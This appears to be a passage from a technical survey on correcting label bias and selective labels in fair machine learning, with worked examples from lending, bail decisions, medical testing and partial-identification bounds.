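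When EM started from the recorded labels, the estimated rates came very close to those in the table. Random starts gave more variable results. In some runs, the model estimated that in the majority group, nearly all negatives had a positive record, instead of 40%, and about 40% of positives did, instead of 90%. The latent label had swapped its meaning in the majority group only, which can happen when half of the people are positive.

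The quality of the fit was not a useful warning sign. With 10 features, the average log-likelihood was nearly the same for the informed start (−7.022) and random starts (−7.024).

Three quantities are free when the features can have any distribution, but the features in the simulation followed simple tree-shaped distributions. A learner that prefers simple structures rules out many rival models, which probably helped EM recover the rates. On data with more complicated dependences, the starting point would matter more, and starting from the recorded labels would mean assuming that they are mostly right in both groups.

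### Known flip rates

If we know how often the process flips labels, we don't need EM. Let h be the chance that a positive in a group has a positive record, and f the chance that a negative does. The recorded share at each value of the features is a weighted average of h and f, and solving for the true share gives

P(Y=1 | x, a) = (P(Ỹ=1 | x, a) − f) / (h − f)

In a0, h is 0.2 and f is 0, so the true share among high scorers is 0.16/0.2 = 0.80. This calculation doesn't use parity. Someone who knows the rates for both groups can calculate each group's share of positives and check whether parity holds.

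*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) turns this idea into a general training method. Users describe the bias in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with some probability. In one example, the rules are that 10% of people in poor neighbourhoods face a negative bias, and that applicants get a loan if they can repay it and do not face this bias. A neural network predicts the hidden label, here whether someone can repay, and the program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label. Training compares that prediction with the recorded label and passes the error back through the rules to update the network.

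The same language can describe other kinds of bias. With measurement bias, the features are wrong but the labels are right. For example, days worked in the past three years understate the job stability of women who took maternity leave. With historical bias, past discrimination changed people's actual circumstances, such as their income, and the labels reflect those circumstances.

Adriaensen and colleagues take the flip rates from background knowledge or from a small set of people with both a recorded and a true label. They don't learn the rates together with the classifier, because many combinations of rates and classifier would fit equally well. By a standard bound, 184 truly positive people from a group are enough to estimate h to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

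That precision can be too low when h is small. In a0, an estimate of 0.3 instead of 0.2 gives high scorers a probability of 0.53, just above the threshold. An estimate of 0.1 gives a probability of 1.6, which is impossible. Halving the error to 5 points takes four times as many people.

In simulations with 10,000 people and known rates, the method came close to a network trained on the true labels, in accuracy and in the gap between groups. This also held when the groups truly differed, whereas methods that enforce equal rates removed the real difference along with the bias. In another test, the true bias probability was 0.3 and the researchers varied the assumed value. Results were best when the assumed value was correct, and small errors in it did little harm.

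They also used Lenders and Calders's data on 856 students, training on the participants' biased predictions and testing on the exam results. The method's F1 score, which combines missed positives and false alarms, was higher than those of other corrections but lower than that of a network trained on the exam results. A simpler program, which assumed that participants never wrongly predicted a pass, did better than the full one. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, so the full program's rates for failing students were probably imprecise.

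One experiment trained a network to recognise a slightly open mouth in celebrity photographs. Training on cleaned labels instead of the original ones raised the F1 score by 10.18%, and the method achieved part of this gain without training the network on cleaned labels. It did much better with a program that linked labelling errors to smiling, high cheekbones and blur together than with a program that used only one of the three. The program's error rates came from the cleaned labels, so the method needs cleaned labels for at least some of the images.

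### People whose label is certain

We can also estimate the flip rates from people whose true label is certain. The share with a positive record is h among people who are certainly positive and f among people who are certainly negative. These estimates will be wrong if we misjudge whose label is certain. For example, treating all high scorers in a0 as positive would give h = 0.16 instead of 0.2.

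Astronomers have used this kind of assumption to correct the labels of galaxies. In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers sorted images into smooth galaxies and galaxies with a disk. In a blurred image, a disk looks smooth. Medina-Rosales, Cabrera-Vives and Miller (2023), in *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning*, assume that volunteers never mistake a smooth galaxy for a disk and always recognise a disk at very high resolution. In between, the chance of missing a disk is

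exp(−α² / 2θ²)

Here α is the galaxy's size relative to the blur of the image, and θ is a constant estimated from the data. Volunteers miss 61% of the disks when α equals θ, and 1% when α is three times θ.

To find θ, Medina-Rosales and colleagues assumed that the true share of disks is the same at every resolution, which is parity with resolution as the group. They then trained an image classifier on 121,984 galaxies, using the same kind of likelihood as above. Their measure of bias is zero when the share of disks does not vary with resolution among otherwise similar galaxies. It was 0.370 for the volunteers' labels, 0.378 for an ordinary classifier, and 0.287 for the corrected one. An older version, which used EM and three measured properties of each galaxy, scored 0.299.

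The correction therefore removed about a fifth of the measured bias. The measure rests on nearly the same assumption as the method, so these figures don't show how many galaxies the classifier got right.

### Three independent measurements

Several imperfect labels for the same person can replace a true one. Suppose three judges label each person, and their errors are independent once we know the true label. The unknowns are the share of positives and two error rates for each judge, seven in total. The three labels have eight possible combinations, whose shares sum to 1, so the data also give seven numbers. With two judges, the data would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

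Let p be the share of examples whose true label is positive. Let d be the probability that a judge says "positive" when the true label is positive, minus the probability that the judge says "positive" when the true label is negative.

1. The covariance of two judges' labels is p(1 − p) times the product of their d values.
2. The average product of all three judges' deviations from their own means is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) times the product of all three d values.
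3. Dividing the result of step 2 by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels the d values and leaves (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)).

If 20% of cases are positive and each judge is right 90% of the time, 26% of each judge's labels are positive. The covariances are 0.1024 and the triple product is 0.0492, which gives 1.5, and p = 0.2 solves the equation. The data would fit equally well if 80% of cases were positive and each judge were wrong 90% of the time. To rule this out, we have to assume that at least one particular judge does better than chance.

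Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem covers the general case, as Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser (2025) explain in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification*. Each measurement has a table of the probabilities of its possible values, with one column for each true category. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. With R true categories, the three measurements determine everything except the names of the categories if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2R + 2. The ranks of three informative yes-or-no labels add up to 6, which is exactly enough for two categories, but three categories would need 8.

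We can apply this result to each group separately to get its share of positives and its error rates, so we can check parity instead of assuming it. The result also shows an advantage of Calders and Verwer's naive Bayes model. If the features really were independent given the latent label, two informative features and the recorded label would supply the three measurements. The circuit drops that assumption to fit the data better, and so loses the guarantee.

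The method assumes that the officials' errors are independent. This assumption fails if, for example, three officials rely on the same unfounded tip and make the same mistake. In the extreme case where they always agree, the method estimates that they are always right.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, address this problem for language models, which tend to mislabel the same difficult texts. They assume that the models' errors are independent only among texts with the same observed characteristics, such as length, topic or writing style, and let the error rates vary with these. Testing this assumption requires at least four labels per text. Four labels give 15 observed frequencies of label combinations for nine unknowns, and the six left over can reveal some violations.

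The aim is to estimate regression coefficients when one of the variables is a hidden label. In one simulation, based on 12,973 political advertisements, the label errors were independent by construction and the true coefficient was 1.314. Using the majority vote of three labels gave estimates with an average error of 0.186, and only 1.8% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The corrected method reduced the average error to 0.002, and 94.8% of its intervals contained the true value.

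The other test used 1,412 real complaints to Chinese authorities, labelled by GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4, so it was not known whether the labelling errors were independent. Expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.04. Labels from each model alone gave values from −1.87 to −0.39, while the corrected method gave −0.84. When the researchers resampled the data, the corrected method's intervals contained the experts' value 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for single models. The shortfall from 95% would be consistent with shared errors, particularly since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 belong to the same family.

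### Latent attributes that are identifiable by design

*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) applies the same theory to a different latent variable. Its method, LatentPre, assumes that the data lack a legitimate factor, such as a student's resilience. Test scores reflect both resilience and family wealth, so a fairness rule may forbid using them directly, but dropping them would also lose the information about resilience.

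LatentPre changes the causal graph in four steps:

1. Remove the arrows into the label from the sensitive attributes and from the features that the rule forbids.
2. Find the forbidden features that had a direct link to the label.
3. Split them into two sets that are as unrelated as possible, and remove the links between the sets.
4. Add a latent attribute that affects both sets and the label but is independent of the sensitive attributes.

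The two sets and the label then act as three measurements of the latent attribute. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the latent attribute has few enough possible values, the data determine everything about the model except the names of those values, outside some exceptional cases. At least two of the three measurements must have as many possible values as the latent attribute. The method estimates the model with EM and then generates a new dataset from it.

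The theorem applies to the edited graph. If the two sets of features were related for some other reason, removing their links does not make the latent attribute equal to resilience or any other real attribute, and it may just be a useful summary.

The researchers tested LatentPre by either reclassifying useful features as forbidden or deleting them. They did this to one feature each in Adult and COMPAS and to six in Census-KDD, a larger census dataset. The table compares classifiers trained on the processed data with classifiers trained on the original data. Discrimination is the difference between groups in the odds of a positive prediction, among people with the same permitted features. Utility is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

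| Dataset | Discrimination, features forbidden | Utility, features forbidden | Discrimination, features deleted | Utility, features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −80% | −0.2% | −75% | −0.4% |
| COMPAS | −46% | −0.5% | −50% | −0.3% |
| Census-KDD | −77% | −4.2% | −83% | −2.6% |

As Zheng and colleagues point out, the drop in discrimination comes mainly from removing the arrows. The latent attribute preserves utility. On Adult, using six latent values instead of one (equivalent to no latent attribute) raised utility by 14.7% when the useful feature was forbidden and by 3.7% when it was missing. The learned attribute was almost unrelated to sex and race in all three datasets. All of these tests treated the recorded labels as the truth, so they cannot show whether the method would correct biased labels.

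### Real data without true labels

Choi and colleagues also could only compare FairPC's predictions with the recorded labels when they tested it on COMPAS (60,843 records), Adult (32,561) and the German credit data (1,000). The table also shows the latent naive Bayes model, a circuit that forces parity on the recorded label, and the constrained logistic regression. The gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions, in percentage points.

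| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | German, accuracy | German, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPC | 88.1% | 0.9 | 82.2% | 2.8 | 64.7% | 5.6 |
| Latent naive Bayes | 88.1% | 3.6 | 63.4% | 13.2 | 49.9% | 8.1 |
| Circuit without a latent label | 87.7% | 2.4 | 83.1% | 8.4 | 68.0% | 5.0 |
| Constrained logistic regression | 87.8% | 0.7 | 78.6% | 0.9 | 71.1% | 3.4 |

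On COMPAS and Adult, FairPC had a smaller gap than the other two probabilistic models, and its accuracy was close to the best. The naive Bayes model did badly on Adult, which suggests that its latent label represented something other than a fair version of the recorded label. The German results are too noisy to rank the methods.

High accuracy here means only that the latent label resembles the recorded one.

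The estimated flip rates can also be misleading. On Adult, the model estimated that about 60% of the truly positive women had a negative record. But the label in Adult is whether a person's income was above a certain level, and it is hard to believe that the census got this wrong for so many women. The estimate is so high because the model assumes parity and attributes every gap between the groups to flipped labels. Its latent label is better understood as whether a woman's income would be above that level in a world with parity.

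### Mistaking selection for label bias

The hidden-label model assumes that no records are missing. In the original running example, all the labels are correct, but 80% of the positives in a0 are missing. The model can still fit that sample perfectly by treating 125 negative records in a0 and 125 positive records in a1 as mislabeled, which gives 37.5% positives in each group.

The resulting classifier accepts high scorers and rejects low scorers in both groups, which happens to be right, but it treats every high scorer in a0 as positive when the true share is 80%. If only 10% of the positives in a0 had entered the sample, no common share of positives would fit both groups, and the poor fit would rule out label bias as the whole explanation. With 50%, many models would fit, and nothing in the sample would indicate that records were missing.

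## How is selection handled when past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded?

Researchers call outcomes selective labels when everyone's features are on file but an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were recorded. For example, a bank keeps records of the applicants it turned down but has no repayment data for them. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant before trial, and a hospital learns whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders a test. These gaps are visible in the data, whereas missing records can go unnoticed.

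Here S=1 means that the judge released the defendant or the bank made the loan, and Y is the outcome that would follow. A patient has a disease or doesn't, whether or not they are tested, but Y is partly hypothetical for bail and lending. For example, a detained defendant cannot miss a hearing. The true distribution is then the one we would see if judges released every defendant or the bank lent to every applicant.

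In the causal graph, the features X and the group A can affect both the decision S and the outcome Y. The decision-maker may also have known something missing from the data, such as how much pain a patient seemed to be in. This is a latent variable U that affects both the decision and the outcome (S ← U → Y). By the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, the recorded outcome rates for people with the same features and group are correct if there is no U, but generally not if there is.

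Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical files, and half have steady work, which the loan officer learns in conversation but doesn't write down.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Accepted | Accepted and repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work (U=1) | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
| No steady work (U=0) | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 410 |

The repayment rate in the bank's records is 82%, but the true rate across all applicants is 70%, because only 58% of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Importance weights don't help, because they give applicants with identical files the same weight.

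### When the file contains everything the decision-maker used

If there is no such private information, a model trained only on people with recorded outcomes is right in principle. But many medical datasets record untested patients as healthy. Suppose 20% of patients with certain features have a disease, and doctors test half of these patients in one group and a quarter in another. The recorded rates are then 10% and 5%, although the true rate is 20% in both groups.

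Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, correct for this with a version of EM. They assume that the features are enough to predict the disease, so that the group affects who gets a test but not who is ill. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the tested patients.
2. Train another model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test, from the features and the group.
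3. Keep the test results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the classifier's current prediction as a provisional label.
4. Refit the classifier to these labels, with an added penalty when its prediction times the chance of a test disagrees with the recorded label. Then return to step 3 until the predictions settle.

The penalty lowers predictions for untested patients, and lowers them more where tests are common. Taken alone, an untested patient with a provisional label of 0.50 would move the prediction to 0.49 if 10% of similar patients get tested, and to 0.35 if 90% do. Models that treat untested patients as healthy usually rate people too highly where doctors test a lot, and the penalty counteracts this error.

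Under the method's own assumptions, though, the probability should have stayed at 0.50, because an untested patient is as likely to be ill as a tested patient with the same features. The method is therefore better suited to ranking patients than to estimating their risk, and Chang and Wiens evaluate it by how well it ranks them.

In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and tested one group twice as often as the other although the disease was half as common there. Treating untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the EM method and 0.815 for training on tested patients alone. But the simulation varied how the disease depended on the features, and in the worst case the tested-only model had an AUC of 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the EM method. The EM method also ranked patients more evenly across the two groups.

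They then used records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had a blood test for sepsis, and hid labels according to simulated testing policies. The EM method's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels. Neither is far above 0.5, the value for random guessing.

An organisation that is still making decisions can also accept some people in order to learn from their outcomes. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach while also allowing for label bias. In its example of university admissions, it assumes that potential is independent of group, that grades are a biased record of potential, and that the university sees grades only for students it admits.

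The FairAll method uses a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each record into a few latent numbers and another rebuilds the record from them. The second network also receives the record's group, so the latent numbers don't need to encode it, and a decision rule that uses only these numbers should treat the groups alike.

The model can also train on rejected applicants. Their features help show what the applicant population looks like, and their payoff to the university is known to be zero, whatever grades they would have earned, while admitted students bring a gain or a loss. The main part of the model can therefore learn from all applicants without importance weights, which become unstable when acceptance is rare. The decision rule also gives every applicant some chance of admission, which guarantees overlap.

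Rateike and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of decisions on three datasets, starting from a harsh rule under which only 10% to 18% of the data was labelled. The table shows the average payoff per 100 applicants and the gap between the groups' acceptance rates in percentage points, both measured over the whole learning process.

| Method | COMPAS, payoff | COMPAS, gap | Credit, payoff | Credit, gap | Health care use, payoff | Health care use, gap |
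|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAll | 6.2 | 10.4 | 20.3 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| FairAll, ignoring people it rejects | 2.3 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Earlier method with a fairness constraint | 3.6 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Earlier method without the constraint | 4.6 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 19.1 |

Using the rejected applicants raised the payoff on every dataset. However, the payoff was calculated as if the recorded labels were correct, while the method assumes they are biased. On synthetic data, where the hidden label was known, the method came close to the best fair rule.

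Such an algorithm also uses only what is in the file, so no private information affects its decisions, and the outcomes it collects are free of the problem in the loan example. The drawback is that its decisions are partly random. Rateike and colleagues call for a general discussion of the ethics of this. A person who receives a loan they cannot repay may be worse off than one the bank turned down.

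Developers also need to know how well a finished model will work somewhere new. Suppose a hospital has 800 young patients and 200 old ones. It tests half of the young and 10% of the old, and a model is wrong for 10% of the young and 30% of the old. The error rate is 11% among the 420 tested patients. Correcting for who got tested gives 14%, the error rate among all the hospital's patients. But in a second hospital, where half of the patients are old, the error rate is 20%.

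Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. They need four assumptions:

- Given the features, testing in the first hospital is unrelated to the outcome.
- The features predict the outcome in the same way in both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of a test in the first hospital.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common in the second hospital than in the first.

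The estimate starts with a model of the error rate, fitted to the tested patients. The model predicts the error for each patient in the second hospital, and these predictions are averaged. The average is then corrected using the differences between predicted and actual errors among the tested patients, who are weighted to resemble the second hospital's patients.

If the error model predicts a 20% error rate for old patients instead of the true 30%, the initial estimate is 15%. The actual error rate among the tested old patients is 10 points higher than predicted, and old patients make up half of the second hospital, so the correction adds 5 points and brings the estimate to 20%. If instead the error model is right and the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is still 20%. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it stays correct if only the error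 model or only the weights are wrong.

Ulichney and Coston tested this on a database of over 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. When they used real patient features but simulated the outcomes and testing, their estimate had the least bias at all three. When they used real laboratory results, the unadjusted error rate was well below their estimate for some outcomes, including a marker of heart trouble at two hospitals, but the true rate is unknown in those cases.

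They also checked what happens when the assumptions fail because an unrecorded variable affects both whose outcomes are recorded and what those outcomes are. Every estimate, including theirs, became biased, and the bias grew with the strength of the variable's effect. In the loan example, the doubly robust estimate of the repayment rate would be 82%, the same as the raw one, because the error model and the weights treat applicants with identical files the same.

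### Inferring what the decision-maker knew

One response to private information is to look for signs of it in the recorded data. For example, an applicant with steady work may have had the same address or phone contract for years. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) build a latent-variable model on this idea to choose a treatment, such as a medicine, from data that show each person's outcome only under the treatment they received.

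They also treat the sensitive attribute as a confounder, a cause of both the decision and the outcome. Drug arrests are an example they take from earlier research. The racial make-up of a neighbourhood can affect how often police patrol there, and also how many arrests a patrol makes. In the notation used here, with S as the decision, the model is

P(u, a, x, s, y) = P(u) × P(a) × P(x | u, a) × P(s | u, a) × P(y | u, a, s)

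The latent variable U is independent of the group A and represents all other hidden causes of the decision S and the outcome. The features are noisy proxies for U and A. Neural networks model the conditional probabilities, and another network estimates each person's U from their features, as in a variational autoencoder. To predict a person's outcome under a given decision, we set S to that decision and compute the outcome from the person's estimated U.

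Madras and colleagues prove that this gives the right effect if the model recovers the full joint distribution, including U. This condition is hard to meet because many different latent variables can fit the same data, as models with a hidden label have shown. At a minimum, the data must contain informative traces of every hidden cause. If the officer's conversation left no trace in the file, the model has no information about it.

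Their experiment shows how much depends on the traces. The data came from an American trial of child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. The researchers simulated treatments and outcomes that both depended on the baby's birth weight, then hid the birth weight. They used the mother's race as the sensitive attribute. In a harder version, they also removed head size and weeks born early, the two features most closely related to birth weight. The table shows the error in the estimated treatment effect, and how far the average outcome fell below that of the best possible policy when the model chose the treatments.

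| Model | Error, all traces | Error, two removed | Shortfall, all traces | Shortfall, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 4.51 | 6.03 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Latent U, race as an ordinary feature | 3.80 | 5.46 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Latent U, race as a confounder | 3.81 | 5.39 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement came from modelling U. Treating race as a confounder made little difference here, though it gave better estimates of how race itself affected the outcome. Without two of the features, the full model's error was about 40% higher.

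### Using a known overall rate

Another response is to use an overall rate from outside the dataset. If the bank knew that 700 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, it could subtract the 410 who did and conclude that 290 of the 500 it rejected would have repaid. Nobody publishes that figure for loans, but epidemiologists estimate how common many diseases are.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, build this into a model of medical testing:

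risk score: r = βX + U

chance of disease = σ(r)

chance of a test = σ(αr + γX)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Doctors respond to the whole risk score, including the part U that only they can see, and α measures how strongly they respond. The coefficients γ capture everything else that affects testing, such as screening rules or poor access to health care. Heckman's model is a special case, with a numerical outcome and normally distributed noise.

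The data alone identify such models only weakly, so Balachandar and colleagues add two domain constraints, facts about the field that restrict the possible answers. The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the whole population with the disease. The expertise constraint sets some of the γ coefficients to zero, on the ground that doctors mostly test according to risk. For example, a patient's height should not affect whether they get a cancer test, except through their risk of cancer. Balachandar and colleagues prove that, on average, fixing one parameter never makes the estimates of the others less precise.

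One study applied its model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested a rate of 2% for all the women. The tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of that 2%, leaving 0.5 points for the untested women, about 1% of whom would have the disease. A model that treated the two groups as alike would overstate the untested women's risk about threefold.

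Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimate of breast cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts what doctors know about the disease. This happened because British screening invitations start at 50, so the younger women who had mammograms had a much higher risk than other women their age. With the constraint, the estimated risk followed a more plausible pattern.

Some of the untested women returned for a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the model's risk estimates. By then, 4.1% of those the model had placed in the highest fifth for risk had been diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The estimated U was also associated with family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had withheld from the model. Of the women in the highest fifth for U, 15.6% had such a history, compared with 7.5% in the lowest.

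But the constraint fixes only the average. How the remaining risk is spread among different kinds of untested women still depends on the form of the equations and on which coefficients are zero. The 2% figure must also be right for the women in the database, not just for the country.

### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Sometimes the records themselves contain the overall rate. Suppose a lender randomly assigns each application to a loan officer, and three officers each receive 1,000 applicants like those in the example.

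| Officer | Accepted | Repaid | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 410 | 82.0% |
| Moderate | 650 | 510 | 78.5% |
| Lenient | 800 | 598 | 74.8% |

Each officer may use private information, but they all draw from the same population. The repayment rate falls by about 3.6 percentage points for every 150 extra acceptances. An officer who accepted all 1,000 applicants would accept 200 more than the most lenient officer, so we would expect the rate to fall another 4.8 points, to about 70%. This is the true rate, and we can find it without knowing which applicants have steady work.

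The last step extrapolates by assuming that the trend continues among the 200 people whom even the lenient officer rejects. If only 60 of them would repay, instead of the 102 in the example, the true rate would be 66%, but the three officers' records would be the same.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used this approach on 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013. A rotating schedule assigned defendants to 268 judges, so assignment was close to random within a given court and shift. The judges released 73% of defendants. For each race, the researchers used the share of released defendants who missed a hearing or were arrested again to extrapolate what that share would be under a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone.

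They wanted these rates so they could measure discrimination. Once we know the overall rate, we can work out how a decision-maker treats people with the same future outcome. In the loan example, the lenient officer accepted 598 of the 700 applicants who would repay (85%) and 202 of the 300 who would not (67%). Doing this calculation for each race shows whether judges treat Black and white defendants who pose the same risk differently.

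The judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same courts and shifts. Arnold and colleagues found that at least 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The rest reflected different average rates of misconduct between the two groups.

The method needs many decision-makers with many cases each, and at least a few who approve nearly everyone. Otherwise the estimate depends on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) applies the same method to pretrial detention and reports estimates from 4.2 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the extrapolation.

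For New York, there seems to be a gap regardless of this choice. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, re-analysed the data with bounds that involve no extrapolation, and their confidence interval for the gap still excludes zero.

Private information causes less trouble here than in other studies that rely on randomly assigned judges. Those studies often assume that all judges would rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how lenient they are. Kolesár and colleagues point out that statistical tests often reject this assumption, as does evidence from panels of judges who rule on the same cases. Arnold and colleagues instead allow judges to notice different things and disagree about who is dangerous, provided that the misconduct rate follows a regular trend as judges become more lenient.

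This approach requires that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. A judge who also ordered some defendants to report to the police every week would violate this assumption. Arnold and colleagues consider it reasonable for bail because bail judges make only that decision.

An overall rate for each group is not enough for a classifier. In the loan example, all the applicants have identical files, so a classifier should report 70% for each of them. Real files differ, so we would have to repeat the extrapolation for every combination of features, and few officers see enough applicants with each combination. Balachandar and colleagues mention randomly assigned decision-makers as a possible source of constraints in other fields, so one could instead use the extrapolated overall rate in a model like theirs, in place of the published prevalence.

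The extrapolated rate also covers only people who came before a judge, and in New York the police give many of the people they arrest a ticket instead. A new arrest counts as misconduct, so if officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, the recorded outcomes of released defendants reflect that bias, and even releasing every defendant would not reveal the actual rate of offending.

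## What can be learned when the true distribution cannot be pinned down?

When we don't have a census, a shadow variable or a reliable overall rate, we can still ask which true distributions are possible and what they have in common. Statisticians call this partial identification. Its results are bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the assumptions.

Suppose all we know about the running example is that positives in a0 were less likely to enter the dataset than negatives, but at least a fifth as likely. Then r is between 0.2 and 1. Selection multiplied the odds of a positive label by r, so the true odds are 0.8/r for high scorers and 0.05/r for low scorers. The last two columns show how accurate two rules would be in all of a0.

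| r in a0 | Share positive, high score | Share positive, low score | Accuracy, accept high scorers | Accuracy, reject everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 80% | 83% |

Low scorers are below 0.5 for every possible value of r, so rejecting them is right even though we don't know r. The best decision for high scorers changes at r = 0.8.

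We could decide about the high scorers by choosing the rule with the best worst case. Accepting only the high scorers is 80% accurate for every r, because that rule is right about 80% of positives and 80% of negatives. Rejecting everyone could be only 50% accurate. Accepting high scorers therefore has the better worst case, though it is about 3 percentage points less accurate than rejecting everyone if r turns out to be 1. Training a model for the worst case over a set of possible distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation.

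### Limiting the influence of unrecorded causes

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, apply this idea to selection. In their model, recorded features (here including the group) can affect entry as strongly as they like, but among people with the same features, the outcome can change the chance of entry only by a limited factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x) ≤ Γ

By Bayes' theorem, the true share of people with outcome y is then between 1/Γ and Γ times the share in the sample. If Γ is 1, this is covariate shift. If Γ is 2, the true share of positives among the high scorers in a0, which is 44% in the sample, could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. The upper limit is 72% rather than 88% because negatives are 56% of this group in the sample, so they must be at least 28% of it in the population.

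For a numerical outcome, such as days in hospital, the worst case has a simple form. The largest losses count Γ times and the rest count 1/Γ times. With Γ = 4, the worst fifth of the losses at each value of the features gets a weight of 4 and the other four fifths a weight of 1/4, so the average weight is 1. The training loss that produces these weights is

L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) × α(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) × max(L − α(x), 0)

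Here L is the ordinary loss and α(x) is the cut-off between the worst losses and the rest. One neural network learns the predictions and a second learns the cut-off. If the prediction model is flexible enough, the method doesn't require knowing how common each kind of person is in the population. A restricted model, such as a straight line, also needs importance weights for the features.

The cut-off has to depend on the features. Suppose outcomes are 4 or −4 in one group and 10 or −10 in another, and two thirds of the sample in each group have the positive value. An ordinary model predicts 1.33 for the first group and 3.33 for the second. With Γ = 1.5, the positive and negative values could be equally common in the population, so the robust model predicts 0 for both. A method with one cut-off for everybody concentrates on the second group, whose errors are larger, and predicts 1.33 and 1.0.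 This reverses the order of the two predictions and leaves the first group's prediction unchanged, so that group gets no protection.

In one experiment, Sahoo and colleagues predicted how long 19,571 patients stayed in intensive care, after resampling the training data to distort the lengths of stay. As Γ increased, the error on the distorted data rose and the error on the original data fell.

A second experiment used the Household Pulse Survey, an American online survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, to predict anxiety and depression scores. The test data came from a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Raising Γ reduced the error on the telephone survey up to a point, after which the error rose. The test was imperfect because more than half of the people sampled for the telephone survey didn't respond either, and the researchers had to estimate the scores from a different question.

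Records with large losses get extra weight because a few badly predicted records may stand for many missing people. But large losses may also come from wrong labels, so methods for handling corrupted data give these records less weight. Sahoo and colleagues point out that protecting against one problem can increase vulnerability to the other. This matters for datasets such as the Dutch benefits data, which had both problems.

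### The marginal sensitivity model

A related model comes from research on treatments, where the worry is that an unrecorded cause affects both who gets treated and how they fare. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It limits how far an unrecorded variable U can change the odds of treatment among people with the same features. If we put selection in the place of treatment, the condition is

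1/Λ ≤ (odds of S=1 given x and u) / (odds of S=1 given x) ≤ Λ

In the loan example, half of the 1,000 applicants with identical files got a loan, so the overall odds of acceptance are 1. The odds were 4 for applicants with steady work and 0.25 for the others, so Λ = 4 is the smallest value that allows both. Each accepted applicant then stands for between 1.25 and 5 applicants, and the average must be 2 because the 500 accepted applicants stand for all 1,000. At most 100 of them can therefore count five times, in which case the other 400 count 1.25 times. To find the lowest possible repayment rate, we give the larger weight to all 90 who defaulted and to 10 who repaid. The repayers then stand for 10 × 5 + 400 × 1.25 = 550 applicants, or 55% of the 1,000.

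The table compares the bounds under different assumptions. The true rate is 70%.

| Assumption about selection | Lowest repayment rate | Highest repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 91% |
| Λ = 4 | 55% | 89% |
| Γ = 1.67 | 70% | 89% |
| No unrecorded influence | 82% | 82% |

Without any assumptions, all 500 rejected applicants might have defaulted, or all might have repaid. The economist Charles Manski proposed bounds based on such extremes in 1989. Λ = 4 and Γ = 1.67 are each the smallest limit that allows what really happened. Γ gives a narrower range because it directly limits the link between selection and repayment, whereas Λ limits the effect of steady work, which only partly determines repayment.

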